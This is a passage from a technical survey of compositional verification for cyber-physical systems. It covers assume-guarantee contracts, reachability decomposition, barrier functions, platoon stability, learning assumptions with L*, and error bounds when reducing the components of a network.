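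A guarantee can be a limit that is met repeatedly rather than permanently. The freeway example in Kim and colleagues' work has two road segments. The upstream segment guarantees that, no more than two steps after each of the first few time steps, the flow of cars it would send on if there were room downstream falls to $d$ or below. This holds with $d = 0.9s + 4$ if the free capacity downstream reaches $10 - s$ just as regularly. The downstream segment, in turn, guarantees this capacity with $s = 0.2d$. The gain around the loop is $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, and the parameters converge to $d = 4.88$ and $s = 0.98$. Congestion may still occur, but only intermittently.

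In *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts*, Al Khatib and Zamani (2020) extend the theorem from two components to any number and also design the controllers. Their algorithm divides the possible assumption parameters into regions and looks for a controller for each. At run time, the component uses the controller for the region that contains the current parameter. If even the finest permitted division fails, the algorithm returns "unknown".

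### Optimising zonotope contracts

Intervals are a poor description of a component with several variables, such as a position and a speed that are closely related. Ghasemi and colleagues use zonotopes for discrete-time linear networks. An engineer fixes the directions of the generators for each component, and the unknown parameters $\alpha$ are their lengths. If the components affect each other through their states, the disturbance that component $i$ must tolerate is

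$$W_i(\alpha) = \bigoplus_{j \ne i} A_{ij}\,X_j(\alpha_j) \;\oplus\; D_i ,$$

where $X_j(\alpha_j)$ is the set in which component $j$ guarantees to stay, $A_{ij}$ is the coupling matrix, and $D_i$ contains the outside disturbances.

For given lengths, a linear program searches for a local controller and a set in which it can keep component $i$ despite $W_i(\alpha)$. The program minimises the distance $V_i(\alpha)$ by which this set sticks out of the guaranteed set $X_i(\alpha_i)$. If the sum of these distances over all components is zero, the contracts fit together. For the two-variable example, the corresponding function is

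$$V = \max(0,\; |a|r_2 + 1 - r_1) + \max(0,\; |b|r_1 + 1 - r_2).$$

When $a = b = 0.5$, it equals 2 at $r_1 = r_2 = 0$ and zero in a wedge whose tip is at $r_1 = r_2 = 2$.

The sum is a convex function of $\alpha$ because $\alpha$ appears only on the right-hand sides of the linear constraints. The set of correct contracts is therefore convex, and a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum. The solution of each linear program also gives the rate at which $V_i$ changes with each length. Adding these rates over all components gives the downhill direction for the whole network, so each program needs to contain only one component.

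If the minimum is positive, no contract with the chosen generators and settings passes the test. The engineer can then allow more generators and try again. But more generators would not help the safe pair with $b = -a$ at strong coupling, because a zonotope can relate variables within a component but not variables in different components.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested the method on random networks. They scattered points over a 100-by-100-unit square, placed a two-variable component at each point, and coupled points less than 10 units apart with a strength of $\lambda/(1 + \text{distance})$. The table compares the method with two ways of solving a single large program.

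| Variables | $\lambda$ | One program, central controller | One program, local controllers | One component at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 s | 0.87 s | 0.011 s |
| 60 | 0.1 | 1,047 s | 192 s | 0.64 s |
| 100 | 0.1 | timed out | 961 s | 3.6 s |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | timed out | timed out | 27 s |
| 20,000 | 0.00001 | timed out | timed out | 217 s |

The times in the last column exclude the time spent building the optimisation problems. Ghasemi and colleagues also reduced $\lambda$ as the networks grew, because each component has more neighbours in a fuller square and the contracts might not exist if $\lambda$ stayed the same. Judging by the density of the points, the total coupling into a typical component is roughly 0.02 at both 100 and 1,000 variables, but only about 0.0005 at 20,000. The results up to 1,000 variables are therefore good evidence that the method scales, but the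 largest network consists of almost independent parts.

### Splitting a reachability computation

The contracts described so far must hold for all time. Reachability analysis can also split a system into blocks one time step at a time, so the bounds can change as the system runs.

In 2016, Chen and Sankaranarayanan proposed a method of this kind for nonlinear systems. The analysis computes the reachable set of each block separately, treating the variables of the other blocks as unknown signals that stay within some region for a short time. It replaces the region when the sets are about to leave it.

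In one step of the two-variable example with $a = b = 0.5$, we can guess that both variables stay within $\pm 0.2$ for the first 0.1 time units. The total input to $x_1$ is then at most $0.5 \times 0.2 + 1 = 1.1$, so $|x_1|$ reaches at most $1.1\,(1 - e^{-0.1}) = 0.105$, and the same holds for $x_2$. Both bounds are strictly inside the guessed range, which confirms the guess. Repeating the calculation with 0.105 as the guess lowers the bound to 0.1002, while the true maximum is 0.0975. The argument also works for nonlinear equations, as long as we can bound the rate of change within the guessed region.

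The loss in one step is small, but it can accumulate because each step discards the relation between the blocks. Suppose $a = 2$, $b = -2$, there are no disturbances, and both variables can start anywhere between $-1$ and 1. If the analysis replaces the reachable set with a box every 0.1 time units, the box extends to 6.9 in each direction by time 3, when the actual values of both variables are within 0.062 of zero.

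Bogomolov and colleagues avoid this accumulation for linear dynamics by splitting only the first set. With $\Phi = e^{A\tau}$ for a time step $\tau$, the set for block $i$ after $k$ steps is

$$X_i(k) = \bigoplus_j (\Phi^k)_{ij}\, X_j(0) \;\oplus\; V_i(k),$$

where $V_i(k)$ contains the accumulated effect of the inputs. Every step goes back to the initial set, so errors from earlier steps cannot build up. In the example, this formula gives exactly 0.062.

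For a system that switches modes, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a set that covers the first time step and split it into blocks.
2. At each later step, compute only the blocks whose variables appear in a guard or an invariant.
3. If these blocks touch a guard, compute the remaining blocks for that time step too.
4. Intersect the low-dimensional blocks with the guard and apply the reset.
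5. Merge the resulting sets, check whether an earlier set already contains them, and otherwise start again in the new mode.

Some of these operations add no error to sets that are already in blocks. An intersection is exact if each constraint of the guard involves a single block. If a guard such as $x_1 = x_2$ links two blocks, intersecting block by block removes nothing, because the guard permits every value of each variable taken separately. The algorithm can instead combine the two blocks for that intersection. A reset is exact if each old block affects only one new block, as when it sets a variable to zero or shifts it by a constant. Checking whether one set contains another is also exact. Splitting the first set usually loses some precision, and merging sets block by block always does.

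The largest benchmark is the 1,027-variable oscillator from the first section, which has 1,024 filters and a counter that limits the run to five switches. The next table shows how running times increase as the benchmarks grow to that size, for this algorithm and for two SpaceEx algorithms, one with a fixed time step and one with an adaptive time step.

| Variables | Decomposed | SpaceEx, fixed step | SpaceEx, adaptive step |
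|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 2.8 s | 20 s | 33 s |
| 131 | 8.0 s | 169 s | 4,670 s |
| 259 | 28 s | 8,700 s | out of memory |
| 515 | 113 s | over 50,000 s | over 50,000 s |
| 1,027 | 509 s | over 50,000 s | over 50,000 s |

The running time of the decomposed algorithm grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. Another algorithm in the same tool intersects sets more crudely to save computation. It took 5,110 seconds on the largest model and still could not prove the model safe, because the crude intersections made the sets too large.

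Unlike components with contracts, these blocks cannot be verified without knowing the rest of the model, because the matrix $\Phi^k$ describes the whole system. Changing one filter therefore means recomputing the matrix. Bogomolov and colleagues also note that there is generally no automatic way to find the best blocks.

### Adding up Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function measures something like the energy stored in a system, and it decreases along every trajectory when there are no disturbances. For a large network, it may be easier to find a function $V_i$ for each component and add them up. Suppose that each satisfies

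$$\dot V_i \;\le\; -\lambda_i V_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\gamma_{ij}V_j + c_i .$$

The weighted sum $V = \sum_i p_i V_i$ then has a fixed upper limit if, for every $j$, the decay $p_j\lambda_j$ is greater than the total $\sum_i p_i\gamma_{ij}$ that component $j$ contributes to the others. With two components, the weights must satisfy

$$\frac{\gamma_{12}}{\lambda_2} < \frac{p_2}{p_1} < \frac{\lambda_1}{\gamma_{21}},$$

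which is possible exactly when $\gamma_{12}\gamma_{21} < \lambda_1\lambda_2$. This is the small-gain condition again.

It also has the same weakness. For $V_i = x_i^2$ in the two-variable example, the usual estimate $2a\,x_1x_2 \le x_1^2 + a^2x_2^2$ gives the condition $|ab| < 1$. The estimate discards the sign of $a$, so the proof fails for $b = -a$ when the coupling is strong.

A dissipativity condition keeps the sign. Let $u_i$ be the total input to component $i$, including the coupling. Each component satisfies

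$$\tfrac12\,\dot V_i \le -x_i^2 + x_i u_i ,$$

where $x_iu_i$, the supply rate, is the rate at which the input feeds energy into the component. Without outside disturbances, the weighted sum of these inequalities has the right-hand side

$$-p_1x_1^2 - p_2x_2^2 + (p_1a + p_2b)\,x_1x_2 .$$

This is negative for every nonzero state if $(p_1a + p_2b)^2 < 4p_1p_2$. Suitable weights exist exactly when the pair is stable, that is, when $ab < 1$. For $b = -a$, equal weights make the last term vanish. In the proof with the disc, an engineer can check each component's inequality without knowing the other component, and the final test needs only the couplings and the weights.

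Weighted sums can give loose bounds when the requirement limits individual variables. For example, if $N$ uncoupled components each have a disturbance of at most 1, every variable stays below 1. The sum of squares with equal weights gives only $|x_i| \le \sqrt N$, which is 10 for a hundred components, because it allows one component to hold all the energy. Choosing different weights for each requirement can tighten the bound, but each requirement then needs a separate calculation.

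The same problem affects barrier functions. A barrier function $h$ is nonnegative on a set that the system cannot leave. A common sufficient condition for this is $\dot h \ge -\kappa h$ for some $\kappa > 0$. If a weighted sum of local barrier functions satisfies this condition, the sum stays nonnegative, but one term may become negative while others offset it. The verifier must therefore check that the set where the sum is nonnegative contains no unsafe state.

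*A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas, 2023) avoids the sum by keeping every local barrier function nonnegative. For each component, a solver looks for a polynomial barrier function and the largest set of neighbour signals for which it works. The neighbours then shrink their safe sets to fit, and the procedure repeats until all contracts are compatible or some component no longer has a barrier function.

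The negotiation fails quickly on the two-variable example with $|a| = |b| = 0.5$ and a safe range of $\pm 1.8$. Each component can stay within 1.8 only if its neighbour stays within $(1.8 - 1)/0.5 = 1.6$. Both must then stay within 1.6, which lowers the bound to 1.2 and then to 0.4, a bound that neither can guarantee even if its neighbour stays at zero. This failure is justified for $b = a$, where the variables can approach 2, but not for $b = -a$, where the real peak is 1.24 and the system is safe.

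If the dependencies contain no cycle, Tan and colleagues' procedure finds compatible contracts whenever the chosen family of sets and polynomials contains any. For identical components, it finds a common contract under similar conditions. For other networks with cycles, a successful result is still a valid proof, but the procedure may miss contracts that exist.

### Disturbances that grow along a platoon

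A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow each other automatically. If each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, the dependencies form a chain with no loops, so the small-gain condition holds trivially. The contracts can still become useless as the chain gets longer.

Suppose vehicle $i$ at position $x_i$ accelerates according to its distance from the vehicle ahead and their difference in speed:

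$$\ddot x_i = (x_{i-1} - x_i - L) + (\dot x_{i-1} - \dot x_i),$$

in metres and seconds, where $L$ is the desired distance. Each vehicle is stable: if the one ahead drives steadily, the follower settles at the distance $L$. But if the speed of the vehicle ahead oscillates at $\omega$ radians per second, the follower's speed oscillates with an amplitude larger by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\omega^2}{1-\omega^2+\omega^4}} .$$

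This factor peaks at 1.47 for an oscillation with a period of about 7 seconds. Ten vehicles multiply the amplitude by 46, so if the leader's speed varies by 0.1 metres per second, the tenth follower's varies by 4.6. Reacting more strongly to the difference in speed reduces this growth, but slow enough oscillations always grow.

Every finite platoon has interval contracts because no loop prevents them, but the contracts' limits grow exponentially with the platoon's length. In a negotiation that starts at the back, each vehicle requires steadier driving from the one ahead, until the leader has to drive at least 46 times more steadily than the tenth follower needs to. A proof for a short platoon therefore gives little information about a long one. Bogomolov and colleagues proved a minimum distance for a platoon of three vehicles that sometimes lose communication. The proof covers unlimited time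 and took 1.08 seconds, but a fourth vehicle would require a new proof.

A different spacing rule solves the problem. Let the desired distance increase with speed, from $L$ to $L + h\dot x_i$, where $h$ is a time in seconds. With $h = 1$ and a platoon that starts at the desired distances, the distance to the vehicle ahead always equals $L + \dot x_i$, and the speeds obey

$$\dot v_i = v_{i-1} - v_i .$$

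If the vehicle ahead stays within some range around the cruising speed, so does the follower. One contract then covers every vehicle in a platoon of any length, and the distance never falls below $L$ while the vehicles drive forwards. At 30 metres per second, each vehicle needs 30 metres of extra road.

A shorter time of $h = 0.73$ seconds prevents every steady oscillation from growing, but other patterns of speed can still raise the peak by about 4% from one vehicle to the next. A verifier who checked only the response to steady oscillations would miss this growth, which could exceed any fixed safety margin over a long enough platoon.

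## Finding assumptions and proving components

The numerical methods in the previous section adjust the sizes of sets whose shapes an engineer has already chosen. Some components also depend on the order of events. For example, a client of a shared server may rely on the server never granting the same resource to two clients at once. An assumption about such a server has to describe sequences of actions rather than only the sizes of sets.

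An assumption must be strong enough to rule out neighbours that would make the component break its guarantee, but weak enough that the real neighbours satisfy it. In the ring of rooms, each room guarantees at least 16 °C and can keep that guarantee with neighbours as cold as 13.5 °C, so any assumed lower limit between these values works. A limit of 10 °C is too weak, and a limit of 18 °C is too strong. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu note that finding a suitable assumption by hand is difficult.

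### Learning an assumption with L*

*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) automates the search for assumptions when the components are finite-state. It uses Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an unknown finite automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The automaton it tries to learn here is the component's weakest assumption.

Their example is a communication channel with two components. *Input* repeats the sequence input, send, ack, and *Output* repeats send, output, ack. The components perform send and ack together. The property to prove is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. The assumption describes what *Input* needs from *Output*, so it involves only send, output and ack.

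The first kind of question, a membership query, is whether a given sequence of these actions is harmless. A model checker runs *Input* in an environment that offers exactly this sequence and checks for a violation. The sequence "output" is harmful because it puts an output before any input. "Send" is harmless. "Ack" is also harmless, because *Input* accepts no acknowledgement before it has sent something, so the sequence can never start.

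After queries about seven sequences, L* produces an assumption that permits send and ack in any order but never output. The second kind of question is whether such an assumption is correct, which the model checker determines by checking the two premises of the basic assume-guarantee rule. The first premise, that *Input* satisfies the property under the assumption, fails on the sequence "input, send, ack, input" because it has two inputs with no output between them, so the assumption should have ruled out "send, ack".

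L* now records whether each sequence is harmless alone and whether it is harmless when an ack follows:

| Sequence so far | Harmless? | Harmless if ack follows? |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes |
| send | yes | no |
| output | no | no |

Sequences with the same entries lead to the same state of the automaton. For example, "send, output" has the same entries as the empty sequence, so it leads back to the start. The second proposal has two permitted states. At the start, the environment may perform ack or send, but not output. A send leads to the other state, where the environment may perform output or send, but not ack. Both permitted actions lead back to the start. *Input* satisfies the property under this assumption. *Output* satisfies the assumption, as the second premise requires, so the proof is complete.

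If *Output* could instead accept several sends before producing an output, the second premise would fail on "send, send, output". The model checker would then run *Input* on this sequence. A violation in this run would be a real error in the whole system, but the model checker would find none, because *Input* never sends twice without an acknowledgement. The assumption was stronger than necessary, so L* would weaken it. After two more rounds, L* would reach the weakest assumption, which the modified component satisfies.

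The procedure always terminates because each proposal has more states than the last, and every wrong proposal has fewer states than the weakest assumption. If the weakest assumption has $n$ states, there are at most $n-1$ wrong proposals. The number of queries grows as $kn^2 + n\log m$, where $k$ is the number of actions and $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample. Once L* reaches the weakest assumption, the first premise holds by definition, and checking the second determines whether the system satisfies the property.

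The weakest assumption can be very large, but leaving some actions out of the interface may make it smaller. In another example, two clients share a server through eight actions, and L* learns an assumption with eight states. Three states are enough if the assumption includes only the four actions that grant or cancel a reservation. A proof with a reduced interface is still valid, but a reported violation may be false. For example, if the interface leaves out client 2's cancellation, the harmless sequence "grant to 2, cancel by 2, grant to 1" looks like two overlapping grants.

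Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore start with the interface actions that appear in the property, recheck every violation against the full interface, and add actions if the violation disappears. They tested this on a model of the resource arbiter in NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. For three users, the assumption had reached 377 states when the run with the full interface hit its 30-minute limit. The run with the reduced interface finished in 12 seconds with an eight-state assumption.

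### Splitting compared with checking the whole system

Learning assumptions automatically made it possible to test whether splitting a system saves work. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tried every two-way split of a set of example systems. They used two verifiers and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks. Splitting made it possible to verify a larger system than the ordinary whole-system check could handle in only a few cases, and then the system was only a few sizes larger. They call the results discouraging. An engineer would also have to find the right split, and a system with 20 modules has 524,287 two-way splits.

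Measurements by Păsăreanu and colleagues show a similar pattern. The table compares the largest versions of their models. Learning uses the reduced interfaces and separates one module at a time.

| Model | Learning | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 47 s | 0.8 s |
| User interface with 5 "artist" modules, property 1 | 6.6 s | 1.2 s |
| User interface with 5 "artist" modules, property 2 | over 30 min | 1.5 s |
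| Rover arbiter, 5 users | 35 s | 28 s |
| Rover arbiter, 6 users | 92 s | out of memory after 600 s |

The whole-system check was faster than learning in 15 of the 16 configurations tried this way. The exception was the arbiter with six users, the only configuration the whole-system check could not finish. Between four and five users, the time for the whole-system check had grown 19-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for learning.

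Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately picked hard properties, which makes learning look worse than it often is. In an earlier study of 13 properties of the gas station and the user interface, learning did better than the whole-system check for most properties, using single-state assumptions. Such an assumption can only rule out certain actions altogether. Splitting therefore seems to work well when the property hardly depends on the neighbour's past actions, and badly when the assumption has to reproduce much of the neighbour's behaviour.

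### Merging the modes of a hybrid controller

L* needs a finite list of actions and definite answers to its queries. For a hybrid component, a query is a reachability question, which no algorithm can always answer.

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu address a similar problem in software with infinitely many states by grouping the states into finitely many classes. A "may" abstraction includes a transition if at least one state in the class can make it, and a "must" abstraction includes it only if every state in the class can. If the "may" abstraction has no violation, neither does the real component, and any violation in the "must" abstraction is real. If neither abstraction gives an answer, the algorithm divides the classes further.

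Random behaviour causes a different difficulty, because a query would have to include a guess at the exact transition probabilities. Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012), in *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples*, therefore learn only from counterexamples to proposed models. They prove that this problem is undecidable in general but decidable if every counterexample comes from an actual execution of the system.

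For hybrid systems with linear dynamics in each mode, Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement Meets Hybrid Systems* (2014), obtain the assumption by merging modes of the controller instead of by learning. In their introductory example, the controller chooses a speed of 1, 2 or 3 every 10 seconds, and the plant's position changes at that speed. Over 1,000 seconds, the controller can make $3^{100}$ different sequences of choices, about $5 \times 10^{47}$. The merged controller has a single mode in which the speed can be anything from 1 to 3. If the position starts at zero, it is at most 3,000 after 1,000 seconds, which proves that it cannot reach 4,000 in that time.

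When each mode has its own differential equations, the method computes the range of possible rates of change in each mode and takes the convex hull of these ranges. In the thermostat from the first section, the temperature changes at between 2 and 4 degrees per minute when the heater is on, and at between $-3$ and $-1$ when it is off. The merged mode allows any rate from $-3$ to 4. It permits everything the real thermostat can do, so the second premise of the rule holds automatically. However, it also allows the room to warm from 1 degree to 3 in half a minute, while the real room takes 0.69 minutes, so it could not be used to prove a requirement about how fast the room warms.

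If the analysis of the plant with the merged controller finds a path to an unsafe state, the program retraces that path using the original modes. If the retraced path also reaches an unsafe set, the program reports the system as unsafe, although this result is strictly inconclusive because the set is an over-approximation. If the retraced path does not reach an unsafe set, the program splits one of the merged modes and starts again. Each split adds one mode, so after finitely many splits the controller returns to its original form.

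Bogomolov and colleagues tested the method in SpaceEx on 36 models of tank networks with 17 to 21 continuous variables. It was faster than analysing the original system in 33 of them, but the savings varied widely:

| Tanks | Flow through each channel | Splits needed | Original | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | anywhere in a fixed range | 0 | 780 s | 15 s |
| 3 | approaches a target value | 0 | 1,544 s | 86 s |
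| 3 | same model, other unsafe states | 1 | 1,669 s | 1,240 s |
| 3 | approaches a target, longer control cycle | 7 | 707 s | 2,159 s |
| 4 | approaches a target value | 0 | 3,603 s | 3,125 s |

A single split removed most of the advantage in the third row, and seven splits made the method three times slower than the ordinary analysis. Merging modes reduces the number of branches but keeps every continuous variable, and the program still analyses the plant and the merged controller together. This may explain the small gains for four tanks. In the 12 four-tank models where the flows follow their own differential equations, the method never cut the analysis time by more than 24%.

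### Component proofs in differential dynamic logic

Deductive verification proves properties of a system in logical steps instead of computing reachable sets. Differential dynamic logic, developed by André Platzer, treats a hybrid system as a program whose statements can include differential equations. The formula $[\alpha]\psi$ means that $\psi$ holds in every state the program $\alpha$ can reach. An engineer proves the formula, and a theorem prover checks each step. Quantities such as a top speed can remain symbols, so one proof covers all their values.

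Müller, Mitsch and colleagues proved a contract theorem in this logic, which they present in *Tactical contract composition for hybrid system component verification* (2018). Each component consists of a controller, a plant with differential equations, and ports for exchanging values. Components share no other variables. The theorem has two main requirements:

- For each component, there is a proof that it stays safe and its outputs meet their guarantees after any number of control cycles, provided its inputs meet their assumptions.
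- For each connection, the guarantee on the output port implies the assumption on the input port.

The connected system is then safe, and the proof doesn't require reasoning about the combined differential equations. Values pass through the ports once per control cycle, so the proof can use induction over cycles even when the components depend on each other in a loop.

Brieger and colleagues argue that earlier deductive methods were limited to particular kinds of component and interaction. Their logic allows components to run at their own pace and exchange messages at any time. The convoy of two cars from the section on circular reasoning gives a compact proof obligation. Let $x_f$ and $v_f$ be the follower's position and speed, $x_l$ and $v_l$ the leader's, $V$ the top speed, $\varepsilon$ the longest time between position messages, and $w$ the time since the last one. The obligation is

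$$\varepsilon > 0 \,\wedge\, w = 0 \,\wedge\, 0 \le v_l \le V \,\wedge\, 0 \le v_f \le \min(V, d/\varepsilon) \,\wedge\, x_f + d < x_l \;\rightarrow\; [\text{follower} \parallel \text{leader}]\; x_f < x_l .$$

In words, if the cars start more than $d$ apart and the follower is too slow to cover the distance $d$ before the next position message, then the follower always stays behind the leader. The formula printed with Brieger and colleagues' example omits the conditions on $w$ and $v_l$, but it needs them. Without the condition on $v_l$, for instance, the leader could start by reversing into the follower.

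The main step of a proof uses the point that the follower would reach by the latest time for the next position message,

$$p = x_f + v_f(\varepsilon - w).$$

As the follower drives, $x_f$ grows at the rate $v_f$ and the second term shrinks at the same rate, so $p$ does not move. The leader never reverses, so if $p$ is behind the leader after a position message, it stays behind until the next one, and the follower is never ahead of $p$. The follower's speed rules from the earlier section ensure that $p$ is behind the leader after every message, whether it reports a position or a speed.

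To prove each car separately, let $m$ be the last reported position, or the leader's starting position if there has been no message yet. Let $A$ be the statement that reported speeds are between 0 and $V$, reported positions never decrease, and position messages are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. With suitable starting conditions, the two obligations are

$$[\text{follower}]_{\{A,\,\text{true}\}}\,(w \le \varepsilon \rightarrow x_f < m), \qquad [\text{leader}]_{\{\text{true},\,A\}}\,(w \le \varepsilon \,\wedge\, m \le x_l),$$

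where $w$ can be read from the clock and the message record. The subscript gives the assumption about incoming messages, followed by the commitment about outgoing ones. The leader's messages satisfy what the follower assumes, and together the obligations imply $x_f < m \le x_l$. An engineer can replace the leader's controller with any other that meets the leader's obligation, without touching the follower's proof.

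In this logic, parallel programs may share the clock and the record of messages, but no other state. This suits cars that communicate by radio, but not adjacent rooms, because heat flows continuously through the walls between them. An engineer would have to model the rooms in a single program or use the continuous-time contracts of Saoud and colleagues.

### Inferring invariants and computing missing contracts

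The point $p$ came from insight into the problem. Much work on automation tries to find such invariants by search instead, and so far it has advanced furthest for discrete systems. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) search for inductive invariants, which are formulas that hold at the start, remain true after every step, and imply safety. An invariant for a whole system is often complicated because every step has to preserve it. They therefore split the system, give each component a contract, and search for a local invariant that only that component's steps have to preserve. Together, the local invariants form an invariant of the whole system.

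They illustrate this with a protocol in which several databases must all commit a transaction or all abort it. The databases alone are unsafe, because nothing prevents one from committing after another has aborted. They become safe if the manager coordinating them never orders a commit before every database has reported being ready, and never orders both a commit and an abort. The manager's local invariant only needs to establish these two facts.

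Dardik and Kang also applied the method to an industrial protocol used at MongoDB, which they describe as beyond the reach of all existing automatic tools. They found an invariant for it semi-automatically, with human help. The local barrier functions in the previous section play a similar role for continuous dynamics.

An algorithm can also compute the contract of a missing component. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) gives one for contracts written in GR(1), a restricted temporal logic that can express conditions that hold at the start, at every step, or infinitely often. In the paper's emergency-braking example, the vehicle's speed in metres per second at the next step may be at most $d - 1$, where $d$ is the distance to an obstacle in metres. The vehicle follows its commanded speed to within 0.5 metres per second, so it is enough for the missing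 supervisor to keep its command at or below $d - 1.5$. Commands cannot be negative, so no permitted command meets this limit if the obstacle is closer than 1.5 metres. The target contract therefore assumes that the distance never falls below 1.5 metres.

The assumption in an earlier model of the same example was too weak. It required traffic to be free of urgent conditions infinitely often and free of warnings infinitely often. Traffic could satisfy this by alternating between the two forever, so the car might never move again. Narter and colleagues instead assume that traffic is free of both at the same moment infinitely often.

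The procedure is sound, but the computed contract may require more of the missing component than necessary, because the exact answer may not be expressible in GR(1). The running time depends mainly on the number of variables it must eliminate and the number of "infinitely often" conditions. Time advances in discrete steps, and the vehicle's physics appears only as the tracking error bound of 0.5 metres per second. Someone still has to prove this bound from the vehicle's differential equations or justify it by measurement.

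### Proofs written by AI

An unreliable AI system can still be useful for writing proofs, because a proof checker rejects any invalid step. It can also be useful for proposing assumptions about neighbouring components, because a bad assumption makes at least one premise of the proof rule fail and so only wastes time.

Continuous dynamics make the proofs harder to complete. A proof needs invariants for the differential equations, like the point $p$ in the convoy. The prover must then decide inequalities over real numbers, and the worst-case time for the general methods grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. An AI system could find the right invariant and still be unable to complete the proof. Specifications also vary more than they do for ordinary software, because each hybrid system needs its own model, safety requirement and contracts, while the absence of memory errors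 means much the same for every program.

Some assumptions are about the outside world, and no component's proof can establish them. The convoy proof assumes that a position message arrives at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. A prover can check everything that follows from this assumption, but only tests of the radio can show how often messages are late.

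## Reducing each component of a network

For a large network, neither reducing the components nor splitting the network into separate problems saves enough work alone. Suppose a network has 50 components with 10 variables each, and the verification method divides every axis into 10 cells. Reducing each component to two variables still leaves 100 variables, or $10^{100}$ cells. Splitting without reduction leaves 50 problems of $10^{10}$ cells each. Doing both leaves 50 problems of 100 cells each.

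A reduction bound also needs a contract, because it gives the error per unit of input. The two-variable model from the section on balanced truncation has a peak error of 0.0354 for inputs of size at most 1, and therefore 0.354 for inputs of size up to 10. In a network, a component's input is another component's output, so a contract has to limit that output before the bound can be used to calculate a maximum error in degrees or volts.

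### How errors grow around a loop

Suppose components 1 and 2 receive each other's outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Their reduced versions, connected in the same way, produce $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$. The local error $\varepsilon_1$ is the largest difference between the outputs of component 1 and its reduced version when both receive the same input, over all inputs that the contract permits. The incremental peak gain $g_1$ measures how sensitive component 1 is to its input. If two inputs never differ by more than $d$, the corresponding outputs never differ by more than $g_1 d$.

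To compare $y_1$ with $\hat y_1$, imagine feeding $\hat y_2$ into the original component 1. The result differs from $y_1$ by at most $g_1e_2$, where $e_2$ is the peak error of the second output, and from $\hat y_1$ by at most $\varepsilon_1$. The same argument works for component 2, so

$$e_1 \le \varepsilon_1 + g_1 e_2, \qquad e_2 \le \varepsilon_2 + g_2 e_1 .$$

Over any finite period in which the signals stay finite, so do the errors. If $g_1g_2 < 1$, substituting the second inequality into the first gives

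$$e_1 \le \frac{\varepsilon_1 + g_1\varepsilon_2}{1 - g_1g_2}.$$

Local errors of 0.01 grow to 0.02 when both gains are 0.5, and to 0.2 when both are 0.95. The contract must cover $\hat y_2$ because both versions of component 1 receive that signal in the comparison. This is convenient because the verifier can find the range of $\hat y_2$ by analysing the small network.

Strong coupling also makes the local errors larger. Suppose each of two components receives $g$ times the other's output plus a disturbance of at most 1, and the reduced components have a peak gain of 1 and an error of at most 1% of their peak input. Their inputs and outputs can then reach $1/(1-g)$, so the local error can reach $0.01/(1-g)$. The original components may have a gain of 1.01, so the error bound for the whole loop is this local error divided by $1 - 1.01g$.

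| $g$ | Limit on the reduced outputs | Local error | Error in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |

Once the product of the gains reaches 1, the formula gives no bound, whether or not the real error grows without limit. Suppose reduction adds an error of up to 0.01 to each output of the earlier pair, $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + a x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_2 + b x_1$. If $a = b = 1$ and both added errors stay at 0.01, the total error is $0.01(1+t)$, which passes 1 after 99 time units. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, the product of the gains is still 1, but the total error never exceeds 0.023.

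In a larger network, each component contributes one inequality. If the gains into each component add up to at most $g < 1$ and no local error exceeds $\varepsilon$, the largest error $E$ satisfies $E \le \varepsilon + gE$, so no output is wrong by more than $\varepsilon/(1-g)$, however many components there are. For the ring of rooms with the heaters off, $g$ is about 0.95 and the factor $1/(1-g)$ is 21. If each room had a detailed model that included walls and furniture but had the same gain, a local error of 0.05 °C could become 1.05 °C in the building.

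### Reducing the whole network or each part

Balanced truncation of the whole network avoids this amplification because its error bound applies directly to the network's outputs. But each state it keeps combines variables from all components, so the reduced model has no separate components to write contracts for.

Leiter and Zelazo (2026), in *Interface-Preserving H∞ Model Reduction of Network Systems*, compared balanced truncation with a method that preserves the network's structure. They used a thermal model of a processor chip with 65,566 states and 30 functional units, each with its own power input and temperature output. Balanced truncation to 60 states gave an error of 0.29% of the model's largest gain. The structure-preserving method kept a separate node for each unit and merged the cells between them into averages. Its error was 38.8% with 60 states and 1.38% with 6,402, but every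 state was the mean temperature of an identifiable region, with about three connections per state, whereas the balanced model connected every state to every other.

Assume-guarantee reasoning might lose less accuracy, because only the signals between components have to keep their meaning, and reduction can freely mix the states inside each component. However, heat crosses the border between two regions of the chip at every cell along it. Splitting the chip into regions could therefore create hundreds of interface signals, and reduction works best with few.

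Reducing the parts separately can change whether a feedback loop is stable. Suppose the output of the two-variable model is multiplied by 0.995 and added to its own input. The model's steady-state gain is 1.01, so the loop gain is 1.005 and the output grows by about 0.5% per time unit. The reduced model's gain is 1.0004, so the loop gain is 0.9954 and the output decays. A verifier who looked only at the reduced loop would wrongly call the system stable. The error formula prevents this mistake because the original component's gain makes the product exceed 1.

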